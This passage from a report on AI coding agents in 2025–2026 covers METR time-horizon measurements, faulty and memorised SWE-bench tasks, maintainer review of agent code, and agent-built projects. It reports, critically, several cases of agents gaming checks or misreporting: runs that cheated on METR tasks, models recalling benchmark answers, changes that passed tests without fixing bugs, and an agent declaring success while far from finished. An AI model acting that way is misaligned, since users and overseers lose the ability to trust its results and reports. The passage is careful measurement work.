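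The 80% figures are therefore too rough to rule out progress on short tasks. They do suggest that agents were not yet dependable on them by November, since somebody would still have had to catch failures on about one in five half-hour tasks.

### How far to trust the measurements

The suite has few long tasks, and estimates for the most recent models depend on them most. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. In January, METR increased the number of long tasks to 31, which cut that ratio to 2.3. It still called the intervals "very wide" and said it was working on more long tasks. When METR first published the Opus 4.5 result, it said it would be surprised if the true horizon were over 20 hours, based on the model's work on particular tasks and METR staff's experience of using it.

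METR also had no valid measured human time for 29% of the tasks in the January suite, so it used an expert's estimate instead. It had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, presumably in part because few people will spend several days on a test. If experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, the reported horizons of the best models are too long.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tested how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look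 twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth from one model to the next.

ErnestScribbler also found that METR makes the horizons too short by counting only successful human attempts. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the recorded length is still two hours. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times would understate the length of those tasks, and the horizons would have grown faster than the trend shows.

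METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long professionals would take on their own projects. The people it hires have never seen the project, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. If a newcomer takes three times as long as the programmer who maintains the code, a task that took METR's people 289 minutes would take the maintainer about 96. She would expect far too much of Opus 4.5 if she read its 289-minute horizon as 289 minutes of her own work.

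The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score it. Real jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and aims that no test fully captures. METR accepts this criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A time horizon also doesn't measure whether maintainers would accept code that passes its tests.

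METR's main defence is that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. In other fields, it found horizons of very different lengths growing at similar exponential rates. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a persuasive argument that agents improved, but it can't show when they became good enough for a particular job, because that depends on the actual length of the horizon, which is uncertain.

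The choice of tasks is the hardest problem to fix. METR said it had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks and that they probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the January suite measures something slightly different from the original. METR considered the new suite better overall, which is reasonable because it has more long tasks and METR fixed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The January result therefore deserves more weight, and it shows no sign of a jump in November.

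### Measurements in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 is further from the trend than Opus 4.5. METR's first estimate, published on 20 February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. Two days after METR corrected its regularisation mistake, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figure as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

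Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 131 days, Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours would have grown to about seven and a half hours by then. The measured horizon for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 60% higher. If the time horizons jumped at all, the jump more likely came in February 2026 than in November 2025. Karpathy wrote his account of December later that February, so his impression of the winter may also partly reflect Opus 4.6.

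But the trend's value still lies inside the interval, and METR's staff warned against taking the estimate literally. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the best models. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. An agent that solves almost all the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200 and get much the same results.

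Cheating also complicated METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, excluding them gave about 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is probably the most relevant to somebody who wants to delegate work, because an agent that cheats on a task has not done it.

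*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, gives results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Its main figures, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, and the best models did it in less than a year. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the horizon's length is again less certain than its growth rate. Even so, the later results suggest that November 2025 was one point in a rapid and fairly steady rise.

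Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

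Horizons on companies' own work are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared those extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, shorter than the 27 minutes METR had measured for Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks a year earlier.

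The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Naam estimated METR horizons for the newer models from a separate index of AI capabilities, because METR had not measured them directly. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete as written, which makes a high success rate difficult to reach at any task length. But OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own data in the same week, finding that its models did worse on the work its employees gave them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

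## Whether code that passed tests was good enough to merge

An AI agent's change can pass every test and still need more work before anybody merges it. Automated tests can check whether a change works, but the maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code also care whether the change is readable, fits the rest of the code and leaves other features alone. In 2025 AI companies routinely judged their coding agents by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scored changes only by whether they passed tests.

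### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request that a human programmer has already resolved. The agent gets the report or request and the project's code from before the human's change, and has to write its own change.

The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passed before and should still pass, so it catches changes that break something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. For the "/diff" bug, the first set might try a filename with an accented letter, and the second might check that ordinary filenames still work.

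Most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. Brand and Denain (2025) reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that engineers judged 39% of the fixes to need less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A very high score would be good evidence that agents could fix small, clearly described faults in Python projects, but not that they could design a feature or work from a vague request.

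Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 62.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 70.2% with a custom harness. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both came out in that period, so the benchmark shows no leap at the end of 2025, though scores were already high enough to leave little room for one.

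### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

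In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. An agent that solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a human change that fixed three faults.

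About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. If no agent could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best agents were already within three points of that.

Yet some models solved tasks of this kind, and OpenAI found signs that they had memorized the answers. The tasks and the human fixes are public, so companies can easily include them in training data by accident. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one human fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

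Faulty tests make scores too low and memorized answers make them too high, so a rise of a few points could come from better programming, better recall or both. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people quote, but anyone can confirm the `get_annotation` fault by reading the published tests.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, reviewing engineers found that the main fault favoured the agents: the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete change could pass.

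### What maintainers made of changes that passed

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of its tasks. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one was from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one was from pytest (a testing tool).

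METR uploaded each change to GitHub as a pull request. The maintainer either accepted it or requested revisions, as in ordinary work, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style.

Of the 296 changes that maintainers reviewed, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any other change that failed the tests, and it included these 31 to check that assumption. They covered 27 tasks, and a valid fix had failed the tests on only one task.

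Maintainers can also reject good work, because they differ over style and design. METR therefore included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score was 50%. An adjusted score of 100% would mean that maintainers accepted 68% of the model's attempts, the same rate as for the human-written changes.

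After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks fell from about 50 minutes to 8 when maintainers rather than tests judged the work, but it warned that the benchmark's tasks are too similar in length for a stable estimate.

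The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. Dividing a raw acceptance rate of 34% by the baseline gives 63% at the low end of that interval and 43% at the high end.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so disagreement over finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

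The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so it is unclear whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's. METR did rule out the explanation that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they reviewed several attempts at the same problem.

### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the problem. The mix differed between models, and a rejection for untidy code is much less serious than one for a bug. The table lists the models in order of release.

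| Model | Changes that passed the tests | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024 version) | 30 | The starting point for comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted changes, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Little rise in acceptance, but many failures shifted from the tests to code quality alone |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
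| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

A programmer who relies on tests and skips review will miss both verbose code and changes that pass without fixing the bug. Verbose code may take her an hour to tidy some months later. Unnoticed failures, such as a bug that wasn't fixed, made delegation not worthwhile in the earlier four-hour example, even though the agent usually succeeded.

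METR gave each agent one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. It thought better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems, including failures to follow a project's conventions, and it didn't conclude that agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they would normally have, and they may have recognised some of the human changes.

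Other parts of the study's design favored the agents. METR removed stray debugging files from their changes and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though many projects require tests.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* pointed out that the study did not include GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, which had attracted much of the recent enthusiasm. The study therefore can't confirm or refute a change in December. It shows that maintainers would want more work on about half of the code from earlier models that passed the tests. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that gaps of two to ten times close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

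### Were acceptance rates rising at all?

METR found that acceptance by maintainers grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. It considered this weak evidence because the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance grew faster than test scores.

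The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* questioned whether acceptance had grown at all. It compared three descriptions of METR's acceptance rates for five models: a steady rise, a single step near the end of 2024, and no change. Each description was fitted to four of the models and used to predict the fifth, with each model left out in turn. No change predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise. The post concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

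Five models are too few to support this conclusion. Predictions based on a steady rise were typically off by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 10 for predictions based on no change. Leaving out the first or last of five points can also sharply change the slope of a fitted line, which favours a flat line when data are scarce. Taken literally, the flat line implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although METR saw a large increase in accepted changes between them. If the method missed that increase, it could easily miss a smaller one.

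GPT-5, the fourth of the five models, also flattens the end of the trend line. It was the only OpenAI model in the sample and had the lowest code quality of the newer models, so the flattening partly reflects a difference between companies.

The acceptance rate can stay flat while the code improves, because each attempt is either accepted or rejected. An attempt that fails its tests and one that needs only tidier code both count as rejections. METR saw many failures shift from the first kind to the second between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.

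The post's argument about the following months was stronger. People reported another step forward with the newest models, but they had made similar claims throughout 2025, and nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for any model after Sonnet 4.5.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

The AIDev dataset provides a much larger sample from real projects. It collects pull requests that five coding agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub. According to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), it includes 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Copilot's pull requests in that study begin on 19 May 2025 and cover 11 active weeks, so the Copilot figures predate the models released that winter.

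Acceptance rates varied by agent and type of task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. Documentation changes did comparatively well across the agents, reaching 92% for Codex, which is unsurprising because poor wording in documentation doesn't stop a program from working.

Copilot's acceptance rate depends on which pull requests are counted. It was 68% when *Comparing AI Coding Agents* kept only the 7,156 closed pull requests that came from projects with certain licences and had a comment from somebody other than the creator. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that Codex wrote acceptable code almost twice as often as Copilot.

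Rejection counts also depend on how a study treats unmerged pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) leaves out those still open and counts any closed without merging as rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Ehsani and colleagues, who examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or a build or test failed. Of these reasons, only a failed build or test necessarily points to a fault in the code.

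Users also choose which changes to submit, so two equally capable agents can have different acceptance rates. Suppose each agent writes 100 changes, 50 of them good. Users of the first agent look at each change before it becomes a pull request and discard 40 of the bad ones. Maintainers receive the remaining 60 and merge the 50 good ones, an acceptance rate of 83%. The second agent opens a pull request for every change, and maintainers again merge the 50 good ones, a rate of 50%.

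A merge also doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code closely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%, but 1,249 of the 11,048 had no comment from a human. Some of those were probably too simple to need one, but maintainers may have merged others without checking them.

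Comparing agents with people avoids part of this problem. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that, in the same popular projects, maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. It also describes a study by Watanabe and colleagues that compared pull requests made with Claude Code to human ones from the same programmers and projects, and again found a lower acceptance rate for the agent. This controls for project and programmer, though programmers may still give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

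### Costs after the merge

Acceptance rates also don't capture problems that appear after a merge. A maintainer decides within hours or days, but a duplicated function or hidden assumption causes trouble only when somebody edits the code again. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also describes a case study of one project, in which agents' pull requests changed the code's complexity less often than humans' did. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents may just have had easier tasks.

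Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a problem that no ordinary test would catch. They asked models to write one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere a C++ program printed one. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly today because the function also writes to the error output. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there.

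The example comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, the company behind the Devin agent. It is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them.

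Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others check that the agent changed only what it needed to, or use a language model to judge the code's style. One runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't detect the bug. A change that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

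Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in Cognition's first results, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon afterwards scored 29.3% on the hardest 50, more than double Opus 4.8's score. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses an older and less strict standard, Fable 5 led by 11 points, 80.3% to 69.2%. The two gains are hard to compare directly because the benchmarks use different tasks.

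Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, made the standard stricter again. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in the previous version, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria test whether the agent did what a careful programmer would know to do without being told. For instance, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

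Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between them grew from 10.4 to 27.8 points when the tasks became broader and the models had to infer more of the requirements.

Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. It also keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, which makes the criteria harder for outsiders to check. Maintainers wrote those criteria, but software applies them, so a score is a prediction of what maintainers would decide, whereas METR's study recorded their actual decisions.

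The best result Cognition reported for FrontierCode 2.0 at its launch was Opus 5.5's score of 45.5%. A maintainer would probably merge a somewhat larger share of the model's changes, because a change can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points for style. If passing changes earned 90% of the points on average, about 51% of its attempts would have passed, and each of the other 49% would have had at least one fault that a maintainer considered serious enough to reject the change.

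## Large projects built by agents, and what inspection found

Cursor published a web browser of at least a million lines of code in January 2026, and Anthropic published a C compiler of 100,000 lines in February. Agents wrote nearly all of both without anyone approving their individual actions, and people often cited the projects as proof that agents could now work unsupervised. Few people will read projects this large line by line, as a maintainer can with a small fix, but both companies released the code, so outsiders could build and test it.

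The table adds a smaller project by a METR researcher who had no product to sell.

| | Compiler | Browser | Card games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compile the Linux kernel | Display web pages | Rebuild two games as text |
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | 1 |
| Running time | Two weeks | About a week for the main run | Not reported |
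| Cost of the model | Just under $20,000 | Several million dollars (outside estimate) | About $20 and $6 |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 1 million to over 3 million, depending on the count | Not reported |

### The compiler, step by step

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a C compiler written in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. He describes the work in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

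1. He wrote down the goal and a few design requirements. The instructions told Claude to split the problem into small pieces, keep notes on its progress and continue until the result was perfect.
2. He ran 16 copies of Claude Code in restart loops with approval prompts off. Each worked in its own container, without internet access.
3. No agent directed the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after it to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the file, and a new session began.
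4. The agents first worked on separate failing tests from existing compiler test suites. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.
5. This division of work failed on the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.
6. Carlini wrote a new test that used GCC, an established open-source compiler, as a reference. It compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the test moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again. With one faulty file among 64, halving the group six times would find it. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files.
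7. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites. It could also compile a working copy of the game *Doom*.

Carlini did not approve individual commands, but he watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to prevent them. He spent most of his effort on these tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. The $20,000 cost doesn't include his time, and a user without his expertise might not have known to use GCC to help 16 stuck agents make progress again.

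He also reported what didn't work. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for it, so GCC had to compile that part instead. The programs Claude's compiler produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but didn't fully succeed, because fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

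### Errors outside the test suites

The compiler failed more often on other programs than its 99% pass rate suggested. According to a bug report on the project's page, it mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group created both generators, found one failing program that did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3. Such errors are dangerous because the compiler reports no problem and the program it produces gives a wrong answer, so they count as unnoticed failures under the delegation rule.

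Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the project a milestone but thought several design choices served to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general. He concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite.

Regehr's next experiment suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for part of the language. He reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the bug, using GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang, as references. After 11 fixes, he found no further errors in about 200,000 new programs from each generator. If the compiler had still mistranslated even one such program in 50,000, testing 200,000 would have had a 98% chance of revealing an error. Regehr pointed out that the compiler's design could easily have been too specialised to repair,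 but was not. However, the generators use only part of C, and he had no doubt that there were more bugs in the compiler's handling of the rest.

He found the compiler impressive at some level, since many programmers could not write one as capable in six months. But he thought it "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers. The 11 bugs were the kind of basic mistakes people make when they haven't read the C standard closely.

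Lattner also questioned how much of the design was new. Carlini had called the project a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access, but a model can learn from existing compilers during training. Lattner saw the structure of LLVM and GCC throughout and thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He didn't object, because he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. But this reliance on existing designs limits what the project can show about agents' ability to build software without a close precedent.

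### The browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began the browser, FastRender, as a side project in November 2025. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several failed designs. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of the work and often declared success when it was far from finished. Lin then had multiple agents coordinate through one shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Some forgot to unlock it, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Carlini's simpler locks caused no such trouble, perhaps because each task had its own file.

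In the final design, planners divided up the work and wrote no code. Each worker did one task in its own copy of the project and reported back to the planner that assigned it. Lin told Willison that once the system was running, people could stop it but not redirect it. According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the agents could check their work against the official web standards in the project's files. They also compared screenshots of their pages with correct images and relied on the Rust compiler to reject some faulty code.

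People still shaped the result between runs. Lin rewrote the instructions after seeing the agents' output, for example to stop them from spending time on obscure features and to make them account for speed.

Cursor announced the project on 14 January, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* linked to the code and showed it in a video. Two days later a programmer tried to build it and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that none of the last 100 commits (saved changes) compiled cleanly and suspected that the browser had never compiled.

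The evidence doesn't support that suspicion. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits took about six minutes. Lin later said his team had deliberately tolerated small errors, because requiring every commit to be correct had brought the system to a halt. He suggested having an agent clean up a copy before each release. That is a sensible way to run hundreds of agents, but Cursor had published the code without a version that outsiders could build.

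By 19 January the project had working build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported that it rendered his own site and Google's home page legibly and mostly correctly, though a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. In a demonstration a few days later, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow to appear. An agent had turned JavaScript off because the engine for running it was unfinished.

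Truell had also described the browser's rendering engine as "from-scratch", with its own JavaScript engine. A forum user, nindalf, pointed out that the project used existing packages to read web pages and style sheets and to run JavaScript, and dismissed it as a roundabout version of the open-source browser engine Servo. nindalf was right about the packages, but Willison took the obvious glitches as a sign that FastRender was not just a wrapper around an existing engine. Lin said an agent had added the outside JavaScript engine as a stopgap while other agents wrote the project's own. He blamed his instructions, which had not listed the packages to avoid.

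People who inspected the code were more critical than Willison, who had tried out the browser. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company sells the software that produced these scores, but Gregory Terzian, a developer of the Servo browser engine who posts as polyglotfacto, came to a similar view after reading the code. He found that the code controlling when a page is redrawn did not follow the web standard, and he thought the approach could never lead to a working browser.

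Lin admitted that an early version had an unsuitable architecture. A later run split the code into many self-contained parts, which left it badly broken. Lin said the agents got it working again within days.

According to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026), embedding-shapes, the critic who couldn't compile FastRender, then built a rival browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days. It had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust packages. Willison put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines by then, 80 times as many. The two browsers don't have identical features, but much of FastRender's code was evidently unnecessary for showing simple pages. That also undermines Software Improvement Group's estimate, based on the amount of code, that FastRender represents 110 person-years of work.

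### Two card games

In March 2026, a researcher at METR (2026) looked for tasks that would be too hard for agents and chose recreating *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. Both are turn-based computer card games with precise rules, which fans have documented in detail online. The researcher asked Opus 4.6 for simplified versions playable in a terminal, with only one of the four characters in *Slay the Spire* and one of the 15 decks in *Balatro*. A single agent worked in a simple loop, with internet access.

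The researcher was surprised that both games were mostly playable, but found many faults after spending two hours with each. In *Slay the Spire*, the map was hard to navigate, many events were missing and some enemies behaved wrongly. In *Balatro*, some purchases had the wrong effect and one card had no effect. The researcher estimated that reaching this quality by hand would take 2 to 8 weeks, though some colleagues thought it could be done faster.

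The *Balatro* result came from a second attempt with clearer instructions for the interface. When the researcher then asked for the complete games, the first attempts were unimpressive, and the one for *Balatro* was unplayable.

In July the researcher examined *Slay the Spire* more closely and found moderate problems that two hours of play had not revealed. This matched a wider impression that agents' work often looks good at first but "worse and worse upon deeper examination", and that a first look at human work is usually more informative. Short demonstrations may therefore lead people to overrate agents' work more than human work.

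### A checklist for demonstrations

Five questions help separate what such a project proves from what its publicity implies.

| Question | Compiler | Browser | Card games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer disclose failures? | Yes, in detail | Failed designs, but not the broken build | Yes, including the failed full versions |
| Did ready-made tests or references supply the specification? | Yes, test suites and GCC | Largely, through web standards and correct images | No tests, but detailed public rules |
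| How much resembled existing public code? | Much of the design | Some parts were existing packages | Unknown; the original games' code is not public |
| Could others build and run it? | Yes | Only after several days | METR reports only the researcher's own play |
| Did anyone maintain it? | Regehr fixed 11 bugs in his own copy | Agents restructured it in a later run | METR reports no further work |

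Whether good tests already exist matters most to a programmer deciding what to delegate. C has decades of test suites, and GCC can provide a correct result to compare against for almost any C program. A company that wants a new billing system has neither, so its programmers would have to write the checks themselves, and those checks would miss the agents' mistakes in anything they didn't cover. The agents building the browser had weaker references than those building the compiler, and they misread one of the standards they had been given.

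The evidence on maintenance is the thinnest. Regehr's repairs show that an agent could fix a large codebase written by another company's agents, provided an expert supplied short failing examples. He had to discard one bad fix, which Codex made in response to an invalid test program. None of this shows what happens when people depend on such code for years and keep asking for changes.

### What one success proves

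Defenders of these projects argue that imperfect results still show what agents can do. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Cursor's Jonas Nelle said he would not replace Chrome with FastRender but called it "certainly better than anything models previously would have been able to do". OpenAI's models wrote FastRender, and the company's Bill Chen valued it as a practical example of their ability, in contrast to benchmark scores.

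They are right about capability, since agents can now write a compiler that builds Linux. The results also surprised informed observers. Willison had expected a browser of roughly this quality by 2029, and Carlini had not thought his result would be anywhere near possible so early in 2026.

But one success is weak evidence of how often the next attempt will succeed. If an agent completes a project 10% of the time, a developer who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one result to publish. Carlini made the same distinction when he wrote that he was testing what models can "just barely achieve today" to prepare for what they will "reliably achieve in the future". Cursor also had a commercial reason to stress success because, according to its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, it soon offered paying customers a version of the harness used to build the browser.

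Carlini's project is more useful for dating the improvement, because he gave every model in the Claude 4 series the same task. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. At about the same time, Lin found GPT-5.2, released in December, much better at long unattended work than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Both men were also improving their harnesses, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the model, but together they suggest several advances over the winter rather than one.

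METR and the research group Epoch AI built a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an agent must rewrite a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had completed one task in 14 hours for $251, where a person would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. Because the benchmark measures a success rate, it gives firmer evidence than single stories that agents became able to rebuild substantial software. However, the agent can check the correct behaviour by running the original, which is impossible when building something new.

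## Whether agents made programmers faster

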